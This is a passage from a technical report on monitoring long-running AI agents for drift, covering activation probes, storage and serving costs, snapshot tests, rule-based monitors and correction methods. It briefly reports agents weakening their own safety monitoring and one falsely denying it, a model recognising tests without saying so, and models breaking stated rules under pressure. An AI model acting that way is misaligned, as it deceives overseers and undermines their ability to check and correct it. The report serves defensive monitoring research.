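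Because the tasks never change, their difficulty can't explain a difference between a probe's readings on day 0 and day 90. Filler controls like those of Ding and colleagues would show how much of any change comes from length alone. In some agents, the experimenter would also plant a false note on day 20, so that the exact start of the problem is known.

To compare the three kinds of signal, the experimenter would set each alarm threshold to give the same rate of false alarms on agents whose success rate did not change, and then record the age at which each alarm first goes off. With 200 attempts per agent at each age, assumed independent, the experimenter could detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to about 73%. A probe score is less noisy than a success or failure, so its alarm might go off first even if the score and the success rate changed on the same day. An earlier alarm would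 still be useful, but it would not show that the internal change came first.

A stronger test would look only at agents whose success rate and behaviour had not changed by day 30. If the probe's reading on day 30 predicts which of them do worse by day 60, the internal signal carries information that the visible signals do not yet have. In symbols, the test is whether

$$P(Y_{60} \mid s_{30}, B_{30}, Y_{30}) \neq P(Y_{60} \mid B_{30}, Y_{30}),$$

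where $s$ is the probe's reading, $B$ is behaviour and $Y$ is the success rate.

The design requires 30,000 task attempts, not many more than Khanal and colleagues ran cheaply with open models. Long contexts would make each attempt more expensive, and the agents would have to do real work between tests, ideally at the pace of a real deployment. With 30 agents, the estimate of lead time would be rough, particularly if only a few of them drift.

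## What would continuous monitoring of representations need in production?

A deployer would need access to an agent's representations to follow them for ninety days, which is currently impossible with most commercial models.

### Who can read the activations

When a deployer rents a model through an API, the provider's servers compute the activations and send back text. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) knew of no closed model whose provider gives users access to its internal states. They also knew of none since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two early commercial models, that had offered the full probability distribution over the next token.

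Providers do read activations for their own purposes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes on the Gemini models its customers use. OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. These safeguards screen for dangerous requests and answers, so a customer would not learn from them that an agent had merely become careless.

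Ordinary customers are unlikely to get access to activations soon, since even specialist evaluators who test models before release still have to ask for it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should get activations by default when a model may be behaving differently because it recognises a test. It cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview as an example of what evaluators can miss by reading only the model's text. In 0.8% of cases the model wrote that it might be in a test, while internal readings indicated unspoken awareness in 6.5%.

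Open weights give deployers access to activations only if they also control the server. Some companies host open models and return log probabilities along with the text, but not activations. According to *Hidden State Extraction*, a guide to the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, an operator can choose which layers to record and whether to include generated tokens as well as the prompt. The operator must also turn off chunked prefill, which reads long prompts in pieces so that they don't hold up other requests. This restriction affects persistent agents most because their prompts are long. *vLLM-Lens* presents a tool that can read activations from models too large for one machine.

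A deployer who cannot read a closed agent's activations might instead give its transcript to an open model and read that model's activations. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested how far one model can stand in for another, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. On classification tasks, the models agreed on the answer much more than on which parts of the input had led to it. Attention patterns were very similar across models but only weakly predicted which parts of the input mattered. A signal can therefore carry over well from an open model to a closed one and still be of little help in explaining why either behaves as it does.

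Using an open model's activations as a substitute for a closed model's has another weakness for monitoring drift. Menon and colleagues found that models differ in whether they continue a drifted history, so the open model's activations might show that a history is risky but can't show whether the closed model will continue it.

### How much to store

Suppose a layer computes 4,096 numbers for each token and the server stores each number in two bytes, so one layer takes 8,192 bytes per token. The table shows how much storage different records would need for a million tokens, assuming a model with 36 layers and steps of 1,000 tokens.

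| What the deployer keeps | Space per million tokens |
|---|---|
| All 36 layers, every token | 295 GB |
| Four layers, every token | 33 GB |
| One layer, every token | 8 GB |
| One layer, last token of each step | 8 MB |
| One projection per token, at four bytes | 4 MB |
| The text itself | about 4 MB |

For an agent that processes 5 million new tokens a day, storing the activations from one layer for 90 days would take about 3.7 TB, while storing one projection per token would take 1.8 GB. The size of activations is also why serving programs don't attach them to each reply. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, calculates that four layers of an 8,000-token prompt come to 268 MB, so the program saves them to a file and returns the file's location.

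Resending the history at every step does not necessarily multiply these amounts. A server with prefix caching keeps the intermediate results for text it has already processed, so it computes activations only for new tokens. Compaction changes the prompt, so the server then has to process the new summary and everything that follows it.

Moving activations off the GPU can add more overhead than storing them. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, which copies activations into a reserved buffer on the GPU and transfers them to main memory in the background. With seven recording points per layer, DMI-Lib slowed batch jobs by 0.4% to 6.8%. The standard recording hooks in PyTorch, the library most of these models run on, slowed the same jobs by 34% to 60%. DMI-Lib slowed live serving at moderate load by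 an average of 6%.

The connection between the processor and ordinary memory still limits how much activation data can be recorded. A server produces activations fastest while it reads a prompt. In a test of prompt reading alone, recording at a few points added 13% to 32% to the running time, and recording at all 325 points made the test take about seven to eight times as long as normal.

When activations arrive faster than the connection can carry them, the operator has to slow the model down or skip recording some requests. One of DMI-Lib's built-in rules skips the requests that joined most recently. This leaves gaps in the record at the busiest times, so an agent that behaves differently under load might look normal because its worst readings are missing. DMI-Lib also supports a safer rule for monitoring, which protects a named set of requests, such as those from the riskiest agents.

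Recording can change the model's output. When DMI-Lib recorded at a few points inside the attention calculation, it prevented the compiler from merging operations, which changed the rounding. Recording the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical, which is another reason to take readings there.

Most deployers could avoid transferring large volumes of activations by scoring them as the model runs and keeping only the scores. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) measured how long scoring took on six open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Taking the last prompt token's activations at every layer and applying a linear probe took less than 0.7 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 100 milliseconds for reading the prompt.

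Deployers who store only probe scores can't apply a better probe to them later. But if the model's weights are frozen and the harness logged the exact input, including its own instructions, they can recompute the old activations from the saved text to within rounding error. The text takes about as much space as one projection. Recomputing activations takes processor time, so a team that is developing probes may still want to keep them on disk. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations for probes that read a single layer. They contrast this with Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which recommends recomputing activations during training because its probes read many layers and storing them all would take more space.

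### What a snapshot test costs

Live readings reuse activations that the model has to compute anyway, but snapshot tests require extra reading. Suppose a test puts $N$ questions of $s$ tokens each to a context of $L$ tokens. If the server reads the whole context afresh for each question, it processes $N(L+s)$ tokens. If it reads the context once and reuses the result, it processes only

$$L + Ns.$$

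Processing a 200,000-token context once, followed by 50 questions of 100 tokens each, takes 205,000 tokens, compared with about 10 million if the context is reprocessed for every question. *BoRP* (2026), a method for scoring conversations with probes, uses the same arrangement to ask many questions about one dialogue.

Commercial prices give a rough idea of the cost, although a hosted service would return only the model's answers, not its internal representations. Weights & Biases' *Serverless Inference* lists DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open model, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.03 per million cached ones. At those prices, the test would cost about $2.00 without caching and $0.34 with it, so testing one agent hourly for 90 days would cost about $4,300 or $720, respectively. Larger models cost more, and a deployer with a hundred agents would probably test each of them less often.

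Putting all 50 questions into one prompt would take even less compute, but the readings would then reflect the earlier questions as well as the agent's history. The filler controls of Ding and colleagues add a second context of equal length. A deployer could avoid some of that extra compute by taking filler readings once for a range of lengths and reusing them across agents that run on the same model, but the filler would match each agent's pattern of turns less exactly.

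BoRP also shortens long conversations by keeping the beginning and end and removing the middle. This cut the computation needed to read them by about 64% without reducing agreement with human raters. The method suits judging a final reply, but it would be a mistake in a drift test because the removed history may be what changed the agent.

### Probes that work on long inputs

The Gemini probes are the best-documented case of a monitor that reads activations in long contexts. Kramár and colleagues trained them to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They used about 3,200 training examples, nearly all short single prompts, and tested the probes on prompts padded with source code. The harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

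The simplest design, a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens, missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts because the many harmless tokens pulled the average down. Suppose tokens in a harmful request score 5, other tokens score −1, and the alarm goes off when the average is above zero. A 150-token prompt with 100 harmful tokens averages 3. A 900,000-token prompt with the same 100 tokens averages −0.999, almost the same as a harmless prompt.

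An attention probe does better in principle, because it learns which tokens deserve weight. Trained on short prompts, however, it still missed 88% of long attacks. Kramár and colleagues therefore changed how the probe combines its scores. Their selected design computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and reports the highest:

$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

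Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its learned weight. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can no longer dilute a high-scoring passage. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its results, also found a design that relies on the highest score.

| Classifier | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Weighted error |
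|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Selected window probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The weighted error combines nine tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Training directly on long prompts gave the best probe on this measure, but it raised the training cost 22-fold because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. A better way of combining scores did nearly as well with short training examples.

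Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, since every additional token is another chance for a high score. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would set one off 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Several of the designs that use a maximum had this problem, and one flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. In a persistent agent, such a monitor would become more likely to raise an alarm as the context filled, even if nothing else changed. A deployer would have to set separate thresholds for different context lengths or score only the text added since the last check.

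Kramár and colleagues also paired the probe with a language model. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompts in between, about 8% of the total. The pair made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap, and cost roughly one fiftieth as much as sending everything to Flash. Anthropic reached a similar design in Constitutional Classifiers++, where a system with probes needed less than one fortieth of the computation of a classifier that examined every exchange. In 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a method that reliably defeated the system on all the target questions about weapons of mass destruction.

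These results support the feasibility of running probes in production, but they do not show that the same probes would detect drift. The Gemini probes were trained on labelled examples of harmful requests. No comparable dataset exists for drifted agents, and a drifted agent can mishandle harmless requests. The long test prompts also consisted of code with one harmful request inserted, whereas the effect of a long history may be spread across thousands of tokens. In that case, averaging probe scores across tokens might work better than taking the maximum.

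The multi-turn attacks, in which harmful intent emerges gradually, are closer to the conditions an agent works in. The selected probe missed a quarter of them, and Flash missed one in seven. Kramár and colleagues studied only the model's inputs, and they say they did not test detecting trouble partway through a run.

An attention probe with a fixed query can monitor an agent without rereading its context. For each head, it can keep running totals of the weights and the weighted scores and update both as each token arrives, so the compute per step stays the same however long the agent runs.

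### Noise from the serving system

Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are. Computers round every sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A change in batch size can change that order, and with it the activations. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured whether this disturbs probes.

The study used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, with batches of 4, 8 and 16 requests and three number formats (a 32-bit format, bfloat16 and float16). Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews by sentiment or text messages as spam, fitting each probe to activations from one configuration and testing it on the same examples under the others. The activations came from either the last token of the prompt or a generated token.

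At the last prompt token, where both runs had read identical text, only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed and no probe's accuracy moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. At the 20th generated token, 2.8% of verdicts changed. Nearly all of these changes came from examples in which the two runs had written different words, where 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the words matched.

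The model's choice of words changed much more often than the probes' verdicts. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of examples and the probes' verdicts at the same position in 0.14%. By the 20th token, the two runs were producing different tokens in a quarter of cases. To choose the next token, the model picks the highest of many thousands of scores, and the top two are often nearly equal. A probe's score is usually further from its yes-or-no threshold.

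A monitor's readings are more reproducible on fixed text than on newly generated text. Snapshot questions provide fixed text if the deployer saves the context and reads the activations before the model answers. Live readings are harder to reproduce because two copies of an agent that start from the same state may soon write different things. Their activations may then really differ, so the normal range for live readings has to include the variation between runs. To check an alarm, the deployer should replay the saved text, because asking the agent to do the task again would produce new text and possibly a different verdict.

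Measuring only accuracy would have hidden the problem. At the 20th token, the share of verdicts that changed was nine times the average change in accuracy, which was only 0.31 points because the changed verdicts largely cancelled out. Khatri recommends reporting how often individual verdicts agree and stating the serving configuration with every result.

The study also gives a rough noise level for the geometric measures. In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically moved an activation by about 1% of its length. CKA stayed at 0.995 or higher, but about 5% of each example's ten nearest neighbours changed. Before setting any threshold, a deployer who repeats a list of questions in an empty context can measure this noise by running the list at quiet and busy hours.

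One configuration, Gemma 3 4B in float16, produced values too large for the format, and every recorded activation from the middle layers onwards became "not a number". In most programming languages, comparing such a value with a threshold returns false, so a simple alarm would not have gone off. A monitor should treat a missing or invalid reading as a fault.

These figures probably understate the noise in production, because the batches were small, the inputs were at most 128 tokens long, and the classification tasks were easier than most safety judgements. Khatri expects probes with smaller margins to be more sensitive.

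### Keeping the monitor accurate

A monitor needs a separate baseline for each kind of task and, if the score depends on length, for each range of context lengths. Five kinds of task and four ranges make 20 baselines. Estimating each average to within about 0.07 standard deviations takes 200 independent healthy readings per baseline, or 4,000 in all. A rare kind of task may never produce enough readings, in which case the deployer would have to generate examples or rely on other checks for that task.

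Changes to the model make baselines obsolete. Michaelov and colleagues note that providers of closed models do not always announce updates, and that accuracy on one test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of the same models. A deployer with open weights decides when to change them, but should still keep a copy of the weights and record the hardware and software used. Changes to the harness matter too. Noël found that a probe's direction depends heavily on the wording used to build it, so rewording a system prompt can be enough to change a reading.

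Recalibrating to the agent on day 60 hides any earlier drift, much as a moving baseline does. It is better to recalibrate on a fresh copy of the agent, using an archive of saved contexts from the first weeks. After a model update, running the old and new models on the same archive shows how much of a shift in readings comes from the new model. The old and new probes need the same comparison after retraining, even if the model has not changed, because training from a different random start gives a somewhat different probe. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs 100 times for this reason.

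Stored activations need the same protection as the text they came from. Fomin and colleagues could identify a prompt's subject area from activations almost perfectly, so a file of vectors can still reveal that a customer asked about an illness or a debt. Deleting names from the saved transcript does not change activations already computed from it, so a deployer who wants a redacted archive has to recompute them from the redacted text. A single projection score reveals much less than a full vector, which is another reason to store scores instead of vectors.

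Somebody also has to review the alarms. At the earlier example's rate of 505 alarms a day, spending ten minutes on each would take 84 hours, the daily work of more than ten full-time staff. Confirming alarms with an independent second test, which left between nine and ten a day, would reduce this to about an hour and a half. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) warn in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout. They add that people reviewing agents also need to know the field. Deciding whether an agent's rejection of a bank customer was defensible, for example, takes someone who understands the rules. That person can't judge the decision from an activation score alone, so each alarm should come with the transcript passage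 that produced it.

Finally, the agent must not be able to change the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The scoring code, thresholds, baselines and logs should therefore sit under an account that the agent's tools can't reach. vLLM has a setting that lets a client choose where the server saves activations, and its documentation warns that such a client can write to any location on the server. The setting is off by default and should stay off wherever an agent calls its own model directly.

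### How far practice is from this

Most organisations have not yet solved the easier problem of recording what their agents do. Srikumar and Nguyen wrote in July 2026 that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents at the scale at which companies deploy them. They use the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Storing and processing a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool request would cost too much, and other companies hold much of the data and don't share it. Monitoring representations would mean handling activations as well as text and tool calls.

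They advise companies to monitor agents according to risk, logging less for an agent that summarises meetings than for one that checks loan applications. They argue that the amount of monitoring currently depends on engineering budgets. As a precedent, they point to network security, where operators record perhaps one data packet in a thousand. They also cite Anthropic, which cut the extra computation its classifiers required from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on every exchange and a more intensive one on the few it flagged.

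A light check on every step suits representations better than sampling one step in a thousand. A CUSUM that needs about ten readings to detect a shift would take about 10,000 steps at that sampling rate, more than in the longest session Ding and colleagues studied. Sampling could still detect faults shared by thousands of similar agents.

EU law and US guidance call for monitoring after deployment but give little detail on how to do it. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, and Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the systems according to the provider's instructions. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, recommends monitoring a system's behaviour in production and planning for monitoring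 after release. Neither document requires or recommends readings of a model's internal states.

As Apollo Research notes, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models includes activations, where appropriate, in the access that a provider's in-house evaluators should have. This provision covers providers' testing of their own models and gives no access to customers who run agents on those models.

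## Which signals should a deployer track, and what should follow an alarm?

Most deployers rent their models and cannot read activations, but they control the harness, which gives them four of the five groups of signals in the table below. The lead times are estimates because experiments so far have not measured them on agents that ran for months.

| Signals | Access needed | Cost | Likely lead time | What they miss | Strength of evidence |
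|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration: model version, prompts, tools, memory software | Harness logs and test calls to the tools | Almost nothing | Longest, because the change precedes the first affected task | Drift under a fixed configuration; silent changes on the provider's servers | Strong that such changes alter behaviour; weak on how much a given change will matter |
| Accumulated state: context length, compactions, memory growth, recall of planted facts | The agent's context and memory | Free for counts; a model call per recall question | Days for recall, if the test comes before a task needs the fact; little for counts | Facts that nobody planted; facts the agent has but fails to use | Moderate for recall, from simulated sessions; weak for counts |
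| Conduct: tool mix, retries, unparseable actions, steps per task | The log of actions | Milliseconds per step | A few steps | Wrong actions that look normal | Moderate for coding tasks; weak for runs of weeks |
| Snapshot tests: rule-keeping, goal statement, format | A copy of the agent's state and the ability to query the model | Often under a dollar to a few dollars per test | Hours to days, if the tests cover the fault | Behaviour outside the tests; an agent that recognises a test | Good for detecting change; weak for predicting harm |
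| Internal readings: projections, probe scores, geometry | Activations, so usually an open model on the deployer's own server | Under a millisecond per probe reading, plus staff time for calibration | A few steps for task failure; unknown for drift | Movement off the chosen direction; a direction whose meaning has changed | Strong for task failure in small open models; very weak for drift over months |

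A deployer starting from nothing should log the configuration and the agent's actions first, because both records take few resources to collect and help explain any later alarm. The deployer should add snapshot tests next, including recall questions like those in AgingBench. These take more resources but are the only signals in the first four groups that hold the task fixed while the agent ages.

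### Changes that a version log misses

A log of version numbers can miss changes in how tools behave. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a test of tools on 16 servers that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The researchers called each tool twice at the start to get a reference answer and to measure how much the tool's answers normally vary. They then replayed identical calls for more than two months. In all ten replays from day 22 onwards, the same seven tools gave answers that differed from the reference, although every recorded server version was unchanged.

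Not every difference is a fault. One tool reported current conditions, so its answers ought to change. Three others seemed to drift only because of the measuring set-up, for instance after a change on the computer that made the calls. A difference is therefore a reason to recheck the tool before the agent relies on it further. A deployer can repeat the same test calls every day at almost no cost.

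Memory software needs the same attention. Many memory systems find entries by comparing embeddings from a separate model. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, replaced that embedding model with a newer version whose vectors had the same length, so the software reported no error. Recomputing every stored vector improved accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while recomputing half of them improved it by 5.0. A deployer who logs the language model's version but not the embedding model's could easily miss a half-finished upgrade.

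### Checking each action by fixed rules

Conduct signals come from the log of the agent's actions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes software agents that re-read files and repeated failed tool calls more often as their conversations grew. Rath's stability index was developed in a simulation, but its measures of tool use also work on real logs. They compare how often the agent calls each tool, in what order, and with what arguments in successive time windows. Arguments vary more than order even between runs with the same setup, so a deployer has to measure that variation before treating a shift in arguments as drift.

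A monitor can also track an agent's behaviour while a task is still running. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LivePlan, which monitors an agent that repairs software bugs. Before the harness runs each action the agent proposes, an ordinary program adds the action to two records. One is a graph of the actions so far, in which a loop shows that the agent is repeating itself. The other is the sequence of phases the agent has gone through, from exploring the code and reproducing the bug to editing and testing.

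The program then applies ten fixed rules. Five of them block the action:

- The agent edits code before it has located the bug, finishes without an edit, or submits an edit without testing it (three rules).
- The agent is going round in circles in its reasoning or its actions (two rules).

The other five let the action run but add advice to the agent's context. They cover staying too long in one phase and revisiting an earlier action. When a rule fires, a stronger language model suggests a next step, at most once every five steps; otherwise the agent receives a standard message. After five blocks in a row, the program lets the action through so the run doesn't stall.

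Across three coding models and two benchmarks, LivePlan raised the share of bugs solved by 5.0 to 15.2 percentage points, at an average extra cost of about $0.08 per bug. The rules ran in milliseconds. On SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested versions without the advising model and without the rules. The table shows the percentage of bugs solved.

| Coding model | No monitoring | Rules with standard messages | Advice every five steps, no rules | LivePlan |
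|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 58.0 |

With advice at fixed intervals, the agent also failed on more of the bugs it had solved without advice, 11 to 17 per model compared with 2 to 7 with LivePlan. Some of these failures are due to chance, because a second run of the same agent can fail where the first succeeded.

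The rules work better as a trigger for advice than as a predictor of failure. On SWE-bench Pro, 86% of the unmonitored runs broke at least one of the ten rules, and on the easier benchmark 78% did, including many runs that solved the bug. If every alarm went to a person, staff would be reviewing most of the agent's work. For example, Liu and colleagues set the limit on staying in one phase at seven consecutive steps, using earlier unmonitored runs in which the longest stretch averaged 5.6 steps when the agent succeeded and 7.6 when it failed. Those averages are too close for any limit between them to separate successful runs cleanly from failed ones.

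LivePlan also depends on a job with known phases, and its runs lasted tens of steps. An agent that handles insurance claims would need its own rules, such as never paying a claim before opening the policy. Such rules are usually easy to write, but they catch only the mistakes that somebody thought of.

### Setting a normal range from repeated runs

LivePlan's limit came from comparing earlier successes with earlier failures. For most signals, a deployer has no failures to compare and must instead measure how much a healthy agent varies. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), a review of 240 documented testing practices, proposes a "variance floor" for this. The tester runs the agent many times on the same task with the same model, configuration, tools and starting memory, and records its actions each time. Behaviour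 outside the resulting range counts as possible drift. The paper does not test this method.

For a signal with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, $n$ repeated runs with average $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$ give a range that should contain 95% of new readings:

$$\bar x \pm t\, s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{n}}$$

Here $t$ comes from Student's distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom and allows for the uncertainty in $s$. With 5 runs the range is $\bar x \pm 3.0s$, and with 20 it is $\bar x \pm 2.1s$, so a deployer with too few runs can miss real drift. A 95% range also gives a false alarm on one healthy reading in twenty, so a daily check needs a wider range or a rule such as CUSUM.

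Richard and colleagues advise a separate baseline range for each class of task and each level of accumulated state. They also warn that a steady average can hide severe instability on particular tasks. Deployers should therefore check results task by task, at least for tasks where a mistake would have serious consequences.

They also suggest keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the agent exactly as it was when it passed its launch tests. The deployer regularly gives the twin a sample of the live agent's inputs, so comparing the long-running agent with a fresh copy becomes a routine check.

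### Testing a change of model

Switching to a new model is the largest deliberate change a deployer makes, and repeated runs are useful here too. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with a written role, four principles and three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. It ran the agent from the same text on three open-weight models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model faced 96 workplace decisions, such as whether to skip a required check when a manager insists, and answered each one five times.

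They also ran every model a second time in a fresh session with nothing changed. Let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be the shares of rule-abiding decisions under the old and new models, and $y_{A'}$ the share when the old model runs again. They count a change of model as drift only if the 95% confidence interval for $y_B - y_A$ excludes zero and

$$|y_B - y_A| > |y_{A'} - y_A|.$$

The repeat runs differed from the originals by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. GLM and Gemma differed by 3.3 points (interval 0.7 to 6.2), and Gemma and DeepSeek differed by 2.5 (0.1 to 5.3), so both pairs count as drift. GLM and DeepSeek differed by 0.7 points, and the interval included zero.

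The interval for that last result runs from −1.8 to +3.5, so a difference as large as the one between GLM and Gemma is still possible. A deployer should decide beforehand how much change is acceptable and approve the new model only if the whole interval lies within that limit. The intervals are probably too narrow, because each model's 480 answers are five repeats of only 96 decisions.

Before each decision, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model expressed strong commitment to the rules in every run, but after the pressure, the models broke the rules in 3% to 6% of runs. Asking an agent to state its goal is therefore a poor snapshot test by itself, and most tests should use decisions with known right answers.

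For other kinds of snapshot test, plain counts can reduce reliance on a judge model. Ding and colleagues counted six features of each answer, including hedging phrases, line breaks and length, and found that the main pattern in the counts agreed with their judge's scores. A trained detector may work too, but the evidence is thin. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.92 for a drift detector that needs only text, measured on 100 prompts handwritten by its developers.

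Kang and colleagues gave every model the same fixed memories, whereas a real agent writes its own notes. Goyal and Ray tested that case with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. When one model took over the other's notes, its accuracy was 9.9 points higher than with its own notes in one direction and 13.3 points lower in the other. Accuracy barely changed when the notes stored facts in a fixed format of subject, relation and value. The handover needs its own test in the direction the deployer plans, with the agent's real notes.

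### What internal readings would add

A deployer who runs an open model can record activations during the snapshot tests already described, with little extra work. The score on a 60-question pass-or-fail test changes only when an answer flips, but a probe score can show a small shift before that. Activation readings on fixed text are also more reproducible than generated answers. Finally, the readings would help when an agent behaves differently because it has recognised a test. Snapshot tests fail in that case, and the model may not mention the recognition in its text, as the figures for Claude Mythos Preview showed.

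No one has yet run the experiment that could show whether internal readings warn of drift earlier than the other signals. An alarm from these readings should therefore lead to more tests, never directly to a correction. When Ding and colleagues steered a model's projection back to normal, its answers did not recover.

### What a correction should contain

When an alarm is real, the deployer has to correct the agent. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitoring improves the timing or the content of a correction. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who talks to a friend about school. After every four turns, four judge models scored the student's symptoms on 18 items from a clinical questionnaire, for a total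 between 0 and 54. Without correction, the symptoms faded and the student sounded more and more like an ordinary assistant.

Some conversations were corrected three times on a fixed schedule. Others were corrected only when the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its first value, a threshold the researchers took from the spread of first scores in uncorrected conversations. The correction was either the full description of the character, a two-sentence reminder, or a new instruction that another model wrote after seeing which of the 18 items had changed. Each correction applied only to the next reply.

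| Correction | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder | After alarm | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After alarm | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | After alarm | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Correcting only after an alarm had no clear overall advantage over correcting on a fixed schedule. It also didn't reduce the number of corrections, because the typical conversation crossed the alarm threshold four or five times. Monitoring helped when its measurements were used to write specific corrective instructions. Even with those instructions, the student's symptoms kept fading, as they did in every condition, and the score fell by almost 8 points, mostly before the first correction could take effect.

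The 87% may overstate the benefit. The instruction targeted the same 18 items that measured success, so it may have raised the score more than it improved performance. Leins and colleagues did not try specific instructions on a fixed schedule, and the model that wrote them also saw the recent conversation, so any of these differences could have contributed. The study tested a role in a short conversation, and it is uncertain how well the result carries over to an agent doing a job.

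LivePlan also found that tailored advice beat standard messages, and this held for all three coding models. Its results seem to differ on timing, because advice triggered by the rules beat advice every five steps. Part of the explanation may be that needless advice can derail a healthy coding run, while reminding a student of its character does little harm. LivePlan's adviser also received the name of the broken rule, so the trigger improved the content as well. An alarm should therefore record which behaviour changed and on which tasks, because a single overall drift score doesn't contain the information needed to write a correction.

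### Ranking the responses

Before choosing a response, the deployer should run the failing tests on a fresh copy of the agent. If the copy fails too, the remedy is to reverse the change in model, tools or prompt, or to pause the agent. If only the long-running agent fails, the five responses below apply, in order of preference.

**1. Human review** comes first whenever the agent can take actions that it cannot undo, because the other responses repair the agent but leave its past actions in place. Review is also the most expensive response, so it should cover only the type of action that the alarm concerns.

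**2. A fresh start from checked state** means opening a new context with a written handoff, after a person or program has checked each item in it against a source outside the agent. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed such resets on long tasks because compaction alone was not enough. The handoff is the weak point because it has to contain everything the next session needs. A fresh start is also a poor fix for drift in tone, because some models shift again within about 25 steps.

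**3. Rollback** restores the last saved state that passes the tests. It is quick and does not require anyone to find the cause, but it discards everything useful the agent has learned since. If the drift was slow, the saved state may already contain the start of it.

**4. Memory repair** removes only the faulty records and whatever the agent derived from them. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) follows the recorded links from a faulty memory to later claims, plans and notes. It keeps those with independent support, deactivates the unsupported memories it can identify, and reruns only the steps needed for the final answer. It corrected the answer in 85.3% of 150 test cases, against 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. But when the agent reused the repaired memory, the failure came back in 26.6%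 of cases, against 12.1% for the alternative.

Repair ranks below rollback because it needs more information. Wang and colleagues told their method which records were faulty, but an alarm doesn't identify them. The harness must also have recorded where each memory came from, and the original history must still be available. Goyal and Ray tried to bring inherited notes up to 90% of the accuracy that the new model reached with its own notes. Rewriting the notes without the raw history failed in all 48 cases. With the raw history, repair succeeded in 34 of 48 cases in one direction of the model change.

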